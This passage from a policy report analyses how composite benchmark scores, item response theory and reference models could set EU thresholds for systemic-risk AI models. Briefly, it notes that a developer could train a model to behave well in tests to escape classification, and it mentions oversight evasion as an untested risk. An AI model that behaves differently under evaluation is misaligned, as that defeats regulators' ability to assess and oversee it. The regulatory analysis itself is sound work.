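| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.73 | 3.71 | 3.70 |

The three means rank these models in the same order. The gaps are small because the models' abilities are fairly even. As long as the scores don't vary too widely, the geometric mean falls below the arithmetic mean by roughly

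variance of the scores / (2 × arithmetic mean)

and the harmonic mean falls below it by about twice as much. Working backwards, GPT-4o's six scores typically lie about half a level from their average and o1's nearly a whole level. Because the variance is a squared quantity, a model that was twice as uneven would have gaps about four times as large.

The researchers tried thresholds from 1 to 5 at intervals of 0.25. On the averages they report, the choice of mean does not change any model's classification at any of these thresholds. It would change a model's classification if the threshold fell between that model's means. At 3.85, for example, GPT-4o would pass under the arithmetic and geometric means but fail under the harmonic mean.

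Moving the threshold had a much larger effect. Eight of the 15 models reach 3.5 on the arithmetic mean, four reach 4.0, and only o1 reaches 4.5. The report favours 4.0 as a level that matches people's intuitions about which models are general-purpose, and cites GPT-4o as a model that passes. But its table puts GPT-4o at 3.90, while two small distilled DeepSeek models pass. An intuitive choice of threshold can therefore be off by a tenth of a level.

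Pass/fail rules also changed the outcome more than the type of mean did. When a model had to reach the threshold on all six scores, the list of qualifying models shrank quickly as the threshold rose. Allowing one or two failures brought several models back. Burden and colleagues suggest requiring three of the four domains, because even the best models have an occasional blind spot. They also consider the arithmetic mean reasonable, because it is the simplest and gives nearly the same results as the other two means. That conclusion is fair for the models they tested, which are all general language models. The similar results are weaker evidence about a model built mainly for coding or biology, where a regulator would most need to know how much one strength should count.

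### Item response theory

ADeLe requires a model's results on individual questions, but regulators often have only its total scores on whichever benchmarks its developer chose to run. Item response theory can work with total scores. It comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare students who sat different exams. It estimates the test-takers' ability and the tests' difficulty together, from the pattern of results.

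The research group Epoch AI uses it for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. When capability equals difficulty, the exponent is zero and the expected score is 50%. As capability rises above difficulty, the expected score follows an S-shaped curve towards 100% but never reaches it, so the last points are the hardest to gain. The slope determines how steep the curve is in the middle.

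Two benchmarks in Epoch AI's data have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and the reasoning test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score

1 / (1 + e^(−0.08 × 4.6)) = 59% on WeirdML
1 / (1 + e^(−0.21 × 4.6)) = 72% on ARC-AGI

Suppose one model has been tested only on WeirdML and scored 59%, and another has been tested only on ARC-AGI and scored 72%. An average of raw scores would put the second model 13 points ahead. Running the formula in reverse gives both models a capability of about 150. The JRC study filled in the missing results in its table, but this method doesn't need to because it uses only the scores that exist. It does need enough models with results on both benchmarks to establish how the two tests compare.

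One score is a weak basis for an estimate, so Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjustment to a common range. Scores near 0 or 100% are weak evidence of capability, since models of very different capability can all fail an impossible test or ace an easy one. A benchmark's influence therefore varies with the model. In the JRC formula, a point on HumanEval always counts the same, but in Epoch AI's method, an extra point on a test that a model has nearly mastered does little to distinguish it from other strong models.

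Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The formula leaves this choice open, because its predictions would be the same if 10 were added to every capability and difficulty, or if they were all doubled and the slopes halved. A score such as 160 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other models' scores. When it launched the index, Epoch AI estimated that five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task that models could complete, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The scale has no maximum and extends over several generations of models. Epoch AI calculated that, by this measure, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months.

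*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now lead the index. Epoch AI's brief of 11 November 2026 gave Fable 5.2 a record 174 and GPT-6 Astra, the previous leader, 169. Lee's earlier analysis, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, had given GPT-6 Astra 166. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model when new results arrive, so an AI model's value can change even if its own results have not. To compare a new model with the reference model, a regulator would have to recalculate both values from the same data or freeze the difficulties and slopes.

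The method still allows strengths to offset weaknesses. If four benchmarks had equal difficulty and slope, the uneven model with scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would get nearly the same value as a model that scored about 0.75 on all four, and the method would treat the 0.2 as noise. Conversely, Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may get a low value even if they are very capable in their own field. It publishes separate values for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, which can rank models differently from the overall value. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164, but on software engineering Fable 5.1 gets 167 and Astra 164.

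Missing scores can also mislead if they are missing for a reason, such as a developer publishing only its best results. Epoch AI counters this by running some tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, which publish bad scores as well as good ones. A public authority would need a similar programme, or a rule requiring providers to report results on a fixed set of tests. But a complete set of scores would remove much of the reason for using item response theory.

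### An index with weights set by its publisher

Artificial Analysis sets the weights in its index by hand, without a statistical procedure. Version 5, launched on 27 October, gives a quarter of the total each to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Its nine evaluations each count for between 5% and 15%, so anyone can work out how a change in one score affects the index. For example, a model that scores ten points higher on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding test with a weight of 15%, gains 1.5 points on the index.

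Artificial Analysis also decides what to leave out of its index, which amounts to a weight of zero. It tests speech and multilingual ability separately, so neither affects the total. In September 2026, it dropped GPQA Diamond because the leading models scored so near the maximum that the benchmark no longer separated them. GPQA Diamond has the largest weight in the JRC study's worked example.

Changing the basket of benchmarks can have a large effect on scores. Version 5 widened the gap from 3 points to 12 between the best model overall and the best model whose developer had released its weights or planned to. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 in early September and 57 under version 5.

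The two indices have also ranked models differently. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) placed GPT-6 Astra five points behind Claude Fable 5.1 and level with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Lee's ECI values put Astra two points ahead of Fable 5.1 and four ahead of Sol. If a regulator had chosen Fable 5.1 as the reference model, Astra would have met the threshold on the ECI but not on Artificial Analysis' index.

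The choice of tests probably explains this better than the formula does. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) fitted an item response model to 40 sets of Artificial Analysis's own benchmark results. Both the resulting capability scale and the company's published index therefore used the same company's tests, and within each version of the index, the rank correlation between the two was between 0.91 and 0.99, where 1 would mean an identical order. *Frontier Lag* (2026) measured how far the models evaluated in academic papers trailed the frontier. Replacing the ECI with Artificial Analysis's index left the direction of its first two main findings unchanged, although the substitute was available for only 55% of the papers. Broad trends thus seem to survive a change of index, but the order of two leading models may not, and a threshold depends on that kind of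 comparison.

### Why a weight is not the same as importance

Weighting four categories at 25% each fixes how they trade off against one another, but it doesn't make them equally important. A category's influence on the ranking also depends on how widely models' scores vary in it and how it correlates with the other categories.

Even when two tests have equal weights, the composite ranking can depend almost entirely on one of them. Suppose models' scores typically vary by 5 points around the average on test A and by 20 points on test B. If the results are unrelated, B accounts for 94% of the variation in the composite and A for 6%, because each test contributes in proportion to the square of its spread (400 for B and 25 for A).

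If the same two tests correlate at 0.8, a model's result on A alone can be used to predict about 75% of the variation in the composite. This makes A look important, but mostly because models that do well on A also do well on B.

*Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2013) measures an indicator's importance by how much the variation in the composite would shrink, on average, if that indicator were held fixed. Across six composite indices, including the Human Development Index and two university league tables, the paper often found large differences between this measured importance and the importance the developers declared. In many cases, correlations in the data meant that no set of positive weights could have produced the declared importance. A regulator that announced "half the score is autonomy" would therefore need to check whether the agentic tests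 account for half the variation in scores between models.

The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the JRC, concludes that weights can express importance only if the method prevents a high score on one indicator from offsetting a low score on another. One such method compares candidates pair by pair and adds up the weights of the indicators on which each one wins. If a regulator used this method to set a threshold, a model would qualify if it beat the reference model on benchmarks with more than half the total weight. The size of each win would not matter, so a model that was one point better in science (weight 0.6) and 50 points worse in programming (weight 0.4) would still qualify. The results can also be inconsistent, because a model might qualify while another that beats it in a direct comparison does not.

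Equal weights also imply a judgement about importance. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, criticises a proposed test of human-level AI that gives ten abilities 10% each. A system that scores 90% on processing speed and zero on long-term memory gets nine points from the two, the same as if the scores were reversed. He argues that a slow system can still learn, while one that retains nothing can't build on experience. His alternative weights, partly based on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, range from 6% for speed to 14% for reasoning. He presents them as a starting point and recommends publishing the equal-weight score alongside. Correlations among human abilities may not carry over to AI models, but publishing both scores would be useful under any weighting scheme.

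### Which method suits which aim

The EU definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones and does not require it to excel at everything, so a method that lets high scores on some benchmarks offset low scores on others seems appropriate. If every provider runs the same tests, the JRC formula or a plain average is probably the best choice, because a provider can calculate its own result and check the regulator's. Item response theory may add some accuracy near the top of the scale, but it would make it harder for a provider to see why its model had crossed the threshold.

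Item response theory is more useful to an authority that wants to survey the whole market from incomplete public results and decide which models to examine. An error at that stage leads to an unnecessary examination or a delay, but does not by itself impose legal duties.

Whether a model is general-purpose depends on its breadth, which the law describes as "a wide range of distinct tasks". A geometric mean or a rule such as "three of four domains" fits that wording better than an arithmetic mean, which a few outstanding skills could raise. The same rules would be a poor choice for classifying systemic risk if a model could avoid the classification by being bad at one thing.

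When the concern is a particular danger, such as help with cyberattacks, no average is suitable, because scores in history and law have no bearing on it. A regulator would do better to set a separate threshold for that skill and let a model qualify by reaching either that threshold or the general one. This requires more testing and a justified limit for each skill, but it catches models that are strong in one dangerous skill and score too low elsewhere to reach the general threshold.

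## Does one score measure general capability, and does that track risk?

A composite score makes sense only if models that do well at one kind of task tend to do well at others. A regulator that uses the score to decide which models need extra precautions also has to assume that more capable models are more dangerous. There is good evidence that overall ability accounts for most of the differences between models, though its share is smaller than the usual figures suggest. The link between ability and danger is weaker and varies by risk.

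### How much one dimension captures

Hobbhahn and colleagues support their method by citing Ruan and colleagues, who found that three principal components explained about 97% of the variation in benchmark scores. But the composite score uses only the first component, which explained nearly 80% in that data. The other two mostly reflected reasoning and programming. In the JRC study's own example, the first three components explain 69%, 18% and 6%, so the composite leaves out almost a third of the variation between models. Together the three explain 93%, but with four benchmarks they would explain at least 75% even if the results were completely unrelated.

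Other teams have used factor analysis, a relative of PCA that models only the variation that benchmarks share. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) studied 29 models, many of them from the GPT-3 generation, and concluded that their capabilities "are not monolithic". They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text). They acknowledge that the statistical fit was poor, as expected with so few models. Ilić and Gignac (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023) took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They found one general factor and a narrower one for knowledge and reading. Kearns (*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, 2026) puts the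 general factor's share of the variation at 65.6%.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Factor analysts usually rotate their factors, redistributing the shared variation so that each factor matches a recognisable group of tests. This tends to split up a large general dimension. The tasks in Burnell and colleagues' data correlate at 0.56 on average, so a single PCA component would have explained at least 58% of the variation.

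Recent studies vary just as widely in how many factors they find. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in results from Artificial Analysis, and Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found one dominant component. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in a much broader set of tasks, including summarisation, dialogue and legal questions. They chose the number using rules of thumb and do not present it as the only correct one. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component and a small second one that is barely distinguishable from noise.

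| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | general factor (66%) and one narrower factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | first component nearly 80%, first three about 97% |
| Hobbhahn and colleagues | 33 | 4 | 69%, 18% and 6% |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | eight factors |
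| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | drawn from a set of 39 | first component about 50% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | one factor, 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | first component 90% |

Models score high on the small second component in Epoch AI's data if they are good at operating a computer and doing simulated office work but relatively weak at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* also acknowledges that one number can't fully describe a model. A single score leaves out this second component, which matters to regulators because working independently on a computer is closer to several of the feared harms than solving mathematics problems is.

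### What the percentage depends on

Part of the spread in the table comes from the number of benchmarks. If K standardised benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component explains this share of the variation:

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

The four benchmarks in the JRC table correlate at about 0.59 on average, so the first component explains about (1 + 3 × 0.59) / 4, or 69%, of the variance. With forty benchmarks and the same average correlation, it would explain only 60%. A small set of benchmarks therefore makes the first component look stronger than a large set would, even when the average correlation is the same.

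The choice of models matters at least as much. Epoch AI points out that correlations rise when a table covers a long period, because almost any test will rank a 2019 model below a 2025 one. A regulator has the harder task of comparing models that are fairly close together. Krakauer divided models by release date. The first component's share was 92% for eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% for four models released from September 2024, when developers began to release models that reason at length. In the later group, scores on tests that reward long reasoning seemed to correlate less with scores on tests of broad recall. Four models are far too few to establish this, as Krakauer says. For the nine models in the JRC table that score at least as high as GPT-4o, which include three reasoning models, the first component's share is still about 73%.

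The correlation between two tests can vary widely depending on which models are tested. In Krakauer's data, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro correlate at 0.04, which would mean that programming and hard general knowledge are almost unrelated. In the JRC table, they correlate at about 0.72.

Failed test runs can also distort the result. Five of the 33 models in the JRC table scored worse than guessing on MMLU-Pro or GPQA-diamond, which suggests that something went wrong with the tests. Without those five, the first component's share rises from 69% to about 77%, so the study's figure probably understates how well one dimension describes the models.

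A higher percentage is not always better, because the easiest way to get a strong first component is to choose similar benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues warn that the score can be only as general as the models and benchmarks used to produce it.

### Why a strong component need not be a single ability

Psychologists have argued about whether one score can measure general ability since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and proposed a general intelligence, g, to explain it. Krakauer separates the statistical claim that a single number summarises the test results well from the claim that a single capacity causes them. People often confuse the two.

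Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that one score could summarize test results well even if no single capacity lay behind them. Suppose there are 100 unrelated small skills, and each test draws equally on 60 of them, picked at random. Any two tests will share 36 skills on average, so their results will correlate at 36/60, or 0.6. With four such tests, the first component explains (1 + 3 × 0.6) / 4, or 70%, of the variation. This is almost exactly the JRC figure, even though the example includes no general ability.

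Model size could also make unrelated skills rise together. Kearns analysed 19 difficult reasoning and language tasks and found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation and correlated moderately with the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. When Kearns used a different statistical model, which included size and let scores follow an S-shaped curve, two large factors replaced the dominant one, accounting for 41% and 36% of the shared variation. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor mainly reflected size. But the S-shaped curve without the size term gave nearly the same split, 41% and 37%, so the curve seems to explain most of the change. Removing the predicted effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, so size leaves much of the correlation unexplained.

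Another possible explanation, from Epoch AI, is that developers work on everything at once. In what it calls the "deep" world, improving one underlying ability makes a model better at every task. In the "contingent" world, abilities have to be improved separately, but developers improve them together because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result.

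A regulator could use the composite score in either case, but in the contingent case it would have to be more careful about skills the benchmarks don't test. Those skills would track the score only while developers kept improving everything together, and a company that specialised in biology or cyberattacks could end that correlation.

### What the score adds to training compute

Observational scaling laws, the method that the JRC study borrows, give a reason to think that the composite score measures more than size, and so gives a regulator information that counting operations does not. An ordinary scaling law requires a developer to train a series of models of different sizes and track how performance changes. Ruan and colleagues instead used existing models from 21 families, such as the three sizes of Llama 2, and linked compute to performance in two steps.

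capability = a + b × log(training compute)

success rate on a new task = 1 / (1 + e^−(c + d × capability))

Within a family, each tenfold increase in compute adds about the same amount of capability, and compute explains more than 90% of the variation in the first component. But a and b differ from family to family because some developers turn compute into capability more efficiently than others, and a compute threshold doesn't account for that difference. The S-shaped curve in the second step converts capability into expected performance on a task outside the basket.

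The researchers used this method to accurately predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using only ordinary benchmarks and data from models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is encouraging for a regulator that can't run long agentic tests on every model. However, the method used several components, and the agent results depended mainly on programming ability, so the first component alone would probably have predicted them less accurately.

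As an independent check, Kearns left out each of the 19 tasks in turn, calculated components from the other 18, and used them to predict the strongest models' results on the missing task. The average squared error was 1.47 with five components and 3.56 with size alone. Capability scores thus predicted performance on an unfamiliar task much better than size did, although this method too used more than one component.

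### Do rankings carry over to other tests?

Defenders of the composite score can reply that a regulator needs to know which models are ahead, not what causes the first component, and that the models' order may be the same whichever tests the regulator uses. To support the second point, Hobbhahn and colleagues cite Salaudeen and Hardt's *ImageNot* (2024). Salaudeen and Hardt built a collection of images as large as ImageNet, the standard test for image recognition, but with very different content. When they trained well-known model designs from scratch on the new images, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

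This is good evidence that a better design on one dataset is better on another. It is weaker evidence about language models trained on different data, because the experiment trained every design on the same data. Epoch AI's more relevant comparison of language-model benchmarks found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. This small gap supports the defenders, since a coding test predicts the ranking on a mathematics test nearly as well as on another coding test.

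But if scores follow a bell curve, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 will put a randomly chosen pair of models in a different order about 23% of the time. Averaging several benchmarks should lower that rate, and models that are far apart in ability will rarely change places. The order is least reliable for models of similar ability, which include any model close to the threshold.

### How many benchmark questions concern the EU's risks

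Even a perfect measure of general capability would be of limited use to a safety regulator if it were only weakly related to risk. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how providers can meet their duties under the AI Act, lists four systemic risks that providers of systemic-risk models must always assess: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

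Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined how closely common benchmarks relate to these risks. They had a language model label 194,955 questions from six benchmarks according to which of the Code's 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies each question tests. Agreement with experts' hand labels on 597 questions was good, at 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

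By the researchers' count, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to CBRN risks, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control. Even the small figures overstate how much the questions test these risks. Of the 3,396 questions in the CBRN group, only 17 test knowledge of CBRN weapons, and the rest mostly concern harmful or unlawful behaviour in general. Of the 844 questions in the loss-of-control group, 813 were included because they concern human values, and these are mostly exam questions about ethical theory. No question in the collection tests whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research. The manipulation figure is high mainly because they counted ordinary factual questions as tests of hallucination, and hallucination as a component of manipulation.

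The study is only limited evidence about the JRC basket, because it left out benchmarks for mathematics and programming and used none of the benchmarks in the basket. However, 59% of its questions came from MMLU, the predecessor of the basket's MMLU-Pro. The full basket would do slightly better because it includes MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, a part of AI research, but the four benchmarks in the worked example probably would not.

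Counting questions also can't show whether a score predicts danger. If the models that pass a history exam are usually the ones that can hack, a high score is a useful warning even though the exam contains nothing about hacking. To find out whether such a link exists, researchers have to compare models' general capability with their results on tests for harm.

### Does danger rise with capability?

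The answer depends on whether a test measures what a model can do or how it tends to behave. On some tests of behaviour, more capable models look safer. Burnell and colleagues analysed 27 tasks, including BBQ, a test of social bias, and TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Both were at least as closely tied to the reasoning factor as a test of mathematical word problems, so models that reasoned well also tended to give less biased and more truthful answers. Prandi and colleagues cite research on "safetywashing", which found that general capability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues included TruthfulQA among the eight benchmarks they used to measure general capability.

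If a regulator judged risk by tests like these, a capability threshold would pick out the models that looked safest. The pattern may not hold for every kind of behaviour, because social and ethical judgement formed a separate factor in the broader set of tasks that Maimon and colleagues used. A good score can also be misleading, because training may teach a model to refuse obviously harmful requests without removing its ability to help with disguised ones.

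Dangerous abilities probably follow general capability more closely, since planning a cyberattack requires programming, reasoning and persistence, which also make a model useful for ordinary work. But a developer can weaken the link by choosing what the model learns. If a developer removed material about cyberattacks from the training data, the model would probably become worse at hacking, though perhaps not by much, since it would keep its general skill in programming and reasoning.

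The change would hardly affect the composite score, because the JRC basket contains no hacking test, so the developer would get no credit for the precaution. More worryingly, a developer could add cyberattack material to a mediocre model and make it considerably more dangerous without changing its composite score much. The effect may be larger in biology, where specialised knowledge could matter more than general skill.

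### A second trigger for harmful behaviour

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) proposes adding safety tests to the capability score. Vanschoren also wrote the capability proposal with two co-authors, and both reports are in the same JRC collection. Vanschoren argues that high capability does not necessarily mean high risk, and that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous if it readily helps with, say, cyberattacks. Under the proposed "dual-trigger" framework, a regulator would classify models by their general capabilities and by the harmful tendencies they show in safety benchmarks.

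To keep costs down, Vanschoren suggests two rounds of testing. The first would run every general-purpose model through a cheap set of capability benchmarks and efficient tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that stayed below the capability threshold and raised no concerns in the manipulation and loss-of-control tests would normally need no further testing. All other models, and any model intended for a high-risk field such as medical diagnosis, would go on to more expensive tests for specific dangers such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks.

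The report describes classification "based on a combination" of capabilities and harmful tendencies, but does not make clear whether either trigger is enough or a model needs both. If either is enough, safety tests can only add models to the systemic-risk class, including weaker models with harmful tendencies. If a model needs both, the tests can only remove models, and a provider could keep its leading model out of the class by training it to behave well in tests. Vanschoren's concern about models behind the frontier fits only the first reading.

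The order of testing is another problem, because the first round checks only for manipulation and loss of control. A model with modest general ability but unusual skill in cyberattacks or biology could pass it. By Vanschoren's own account, tests for those two first-round risks are still at an early stage, while cybersecurity testing is fairly mature. A regulator could close much of this gap by adding short hacking and biology tests to the first round, so that a poor general score would not exempt a model from the tests most likely to reveal its particular danger.

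## How does a reference model turn a score into a threshold?

A composite score ranks models, but it does not show how high a model has to score before extra legal duties make sense. Hobbhahn and colleagues have the regulator decide that by choosing a reference model. Few people could say whether the threshold should be 0.9 or 1.1, but people who have used GPT-4o can argue sensibly about whether it is capable enough to need extra precautions.

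### From a borderline model to a number

Once the regulator publishes the reference model's score, the provider of a new model can compare that model's score with it. Under the Act's "match or exceed" wording, a model that equals the reference score should qualify, and so should the reference model itself.

The study describes the reference model as one on the border of inclusion but doesn't specify which side of the border it is on. It is more exact about updating the threshold, which should separate the least capable model in the most advanced group from the most capable model outside it. In the worked example, GPT-4o is the last model inside the group at 0.993, and the November 2024 version of Mistral Large is the first outside it at 0.942. Any threshold between these scores produces the same list, but a new model scoring 0.96 would qualify under only some of those thresholds. The highest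 threshold that still includes GPT-4o is GPT-4o's score.

Examiners solve a similar problem when they set a pass mark. In the borderline-group method, which medical schools use for clinical exams, assessors identify the candidates whose competence seems to be right between a pass and a fail. The examiners then set the pass mark at that group's average or median score.

They use a group because any one candidate may have an unusual mix of strengths. A regulator could do the same. If it considered Qwen2.5-72B (1.11), GPT-4o (0.99) and Mistral Large (0.94) all borderline, it could set the threshold at the median, which is GPT-4o's score, or at the mean of 1.01, which GPT-4o would narrowly miss. Using several models would make the threshold depend less on one company's product, but a single named model is easier to explain.

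In the clinical exam, the assessors' verdict on a candidate is separate from the marks. A regulator would likewise need evidence other than benchmark scores to call GPT-4o borderline, or the choice would be circular. That evidence could include what people have managed to do with the model or how it performed in tests for dangerous skills. Hobbhahn and colleagues offer no such evidence for GPT-4o and say they chose it arbitrarily.

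### Three reference models on the same table

The choice makes a large difference to how many of the 33 models qualify.

| Reference model | Threshold | Models at or above it | Next model below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.49 | 14 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 9 | Mistral Large, 0.94 |
| o1-preview | 2.79 | 2 | o1-mini, 2.53 |

Models are spread unevenly along the scale. Moving the threshold from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4o raises it by only 0.50 but removes five models. The step from GPT-4o to o1-preview is more than three times as large but removes only seven. A regulator that sets its threshold where models are close together will therefore have more disputes about small differences and more cases in which measurement error could decide the outcome.

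The study uses GPT-4o as its example for February 2025 and suggests that by July OpenAI's o1 or Claude Sonnet 4 would be a more realistic choice. Neither is in the table, though the earlier o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini are. A regulator would have to run the tests on either model before using it as the reference. How strict the choice should be is a policy question, but the procedure is the same for any model.

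### What the regulator has to fix in advance

The regulator has to name one exact version of the reference model, the service or file it came from, and the date of the test. The name "GPT-4o" is not precise enough, because OpenAI released several dated versions under it in 2024. The table gives a date for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but doesn't specify which GPT-4o the researchers tested. The host also matters for open models, because it may compress a model to run it more cheaply. The table's Qwen2.5-72B is a "Turbo" version served by the cloud company Together.

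Using a reference model also requires fixed test settings. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, Hobbhahn and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, to 1. For the agentic benchmarks, they suggest giving every model a command line, a Python tool and a file editor. They don't look for the best possible set-up, because the threshold depends only on how models compare with one another. This works if the set-up suits the reference model and the new model about equally well.

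DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, ranks 31st of 33, while DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built on, ranks fifth. According to the study, R1 kept running out of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, before it could submit an answer. The limit was more than enough for an ordinary chatbot but too low for a model that reasons at length. The settings therefore have to include a token limit and, for models that offer a choice, the level of reasoning effort. OpenAI lets users set o3-mini to low, medium or high effort, and the table does not show which one the researchers used.

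It makes sense to test the reference model more carefully than any other, with more runs and an independent check, because an error in testing it moves the threshold for every model instead of affecting only one model's classification.

Companies also retire old models, so the regulator should store the reference model's four benchmark results as well as its composite score. The formula changes when the regulator adds models to the table, and 0.99 then no longer represents GPT-4o's level. The regulator can enter the four original results in the new formula to get the equivalent threshold.

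Stored results are less useful when the basket changes. If the regulator replaces HumanEval with a harder programming test, it needs the reference model's score on the new test, which it can't get if the company has withdrawn the model. The regulator could avoid this problem by choosing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and keeping a copy to test again years later. It could also ask the provider of a closed model for continued access, or choose a new reference model every time the basket changes.

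### Cheaper tests first

Most models are far below the threshold, so Hobbhahn and colleagues propose ruling them out early. A provider first runs MMLU-Pro. If the model scores below 65%, the regulator assumes it lacks high-impact capabilities, and testing stops. Otherwise, the provider runs GPQA-diamond and MATH level 5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this stage take the remaining tests, including the expensive agentic ones, and receive a composite score. Hobbhahn and colleagues describe the percentages as illustrative.

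With the table's scores, the first step removes 19 of the 33 models and leaves 14. The second removes Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 3.1 70B, so 11 go on to full testing. These are the nine models at or above GPT-4o's score, plus Mistral Large and Amazon's Nova Pro, which are just below it. This count assumes that failing either test in the second step rules a model out. The study's wording could also mean that a model has to fail both, in which case the second step would remove only Llama 3.1 70B and 13 would go on.

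With GPT-4o as the reference, the cut-offs let the regulator skip the expensive tests for 22 models without excluding any that would have qualified. They work much worse with other references. If the regulator chose Claude 3 Opus, the second step would rule out the reference model itself, which scored 37.7% on MATH level 5. It would also rule out Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o mini, although both have higher composite scores than Claude 3 Opus. With o1-preview as the reference, the regulator would run the full tests on 11 models, and nine would not qualify. The regulator therefore has to reset the cut-offs whenever it changes the reference model.

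The early steps also change the rule itself, because a cut-off does not let good results elsewhere make up for a weak one. Suppose a new model matches GPT-4o on GPQA-diamond and HumanEval, scores 60% on MATH level 5 and gets 64% on MMLU-Pro. Its composite score would be slightly higher than GPT-4o's:

gain on MATH level 5: 2.30 × (0.600 − 0.476) = 0.29
loss on MMLU-Pro: 2.60 × (0.735 − 0.640) = 0.25

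But it would never receive that score, because it would fail the first step by one percentage point.

Lowering the cut-off makes such cases rarer but can't eliminate them, because a model that matched the table's best results on the other three tests would have a composite of 1.20 even if it scored zero on MMLU-Pro. The early steps are reasonable only because such lopsided results are very rare outside failed test runs. DeepSeek-R1 scored 49.9% on MMLU-Pro in a faulty run, so the first step would have dismissed it. A regulator could guard against this by checking any low score that is inconsistent with the provider's published results.

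### Where the score and the compute threshold disagree

Three models in the table come out on opposite sides of the two kinds of threshold. A common approximation puts the compute for a training run at six operations per parameter for every token of training text. With the figures that the developers published, this gives:

Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10^25
Qwen2.5-72B: 6 × 72.7 billion × 18 trillion = 7.9 × 10^24
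DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for each token, so the calculation counts only those.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Compute threshold of 10^25 | Composite score | Threshold set by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | above | 0.52 | below |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | below | 1.11 | above |
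| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | below | 1.83 | above |

Llama 3.1 405B took more than eleven times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3 but scored much lower. Llama nearly matched GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro but was eight percentage points behind on GPQA-diamond, or about 16 of its 198 questions. That difference accounts for more than half of the gap between their composite scores.

The estimates leave out fine-tuning and any compute used to generate training data. Including these could put Qwen2.5-72B above 10^25 FLOP, since its estimate is only about a fifth below that. DeepSeek-V3 would probably stay below, since its total would have to roughly triple to reach 10^25.

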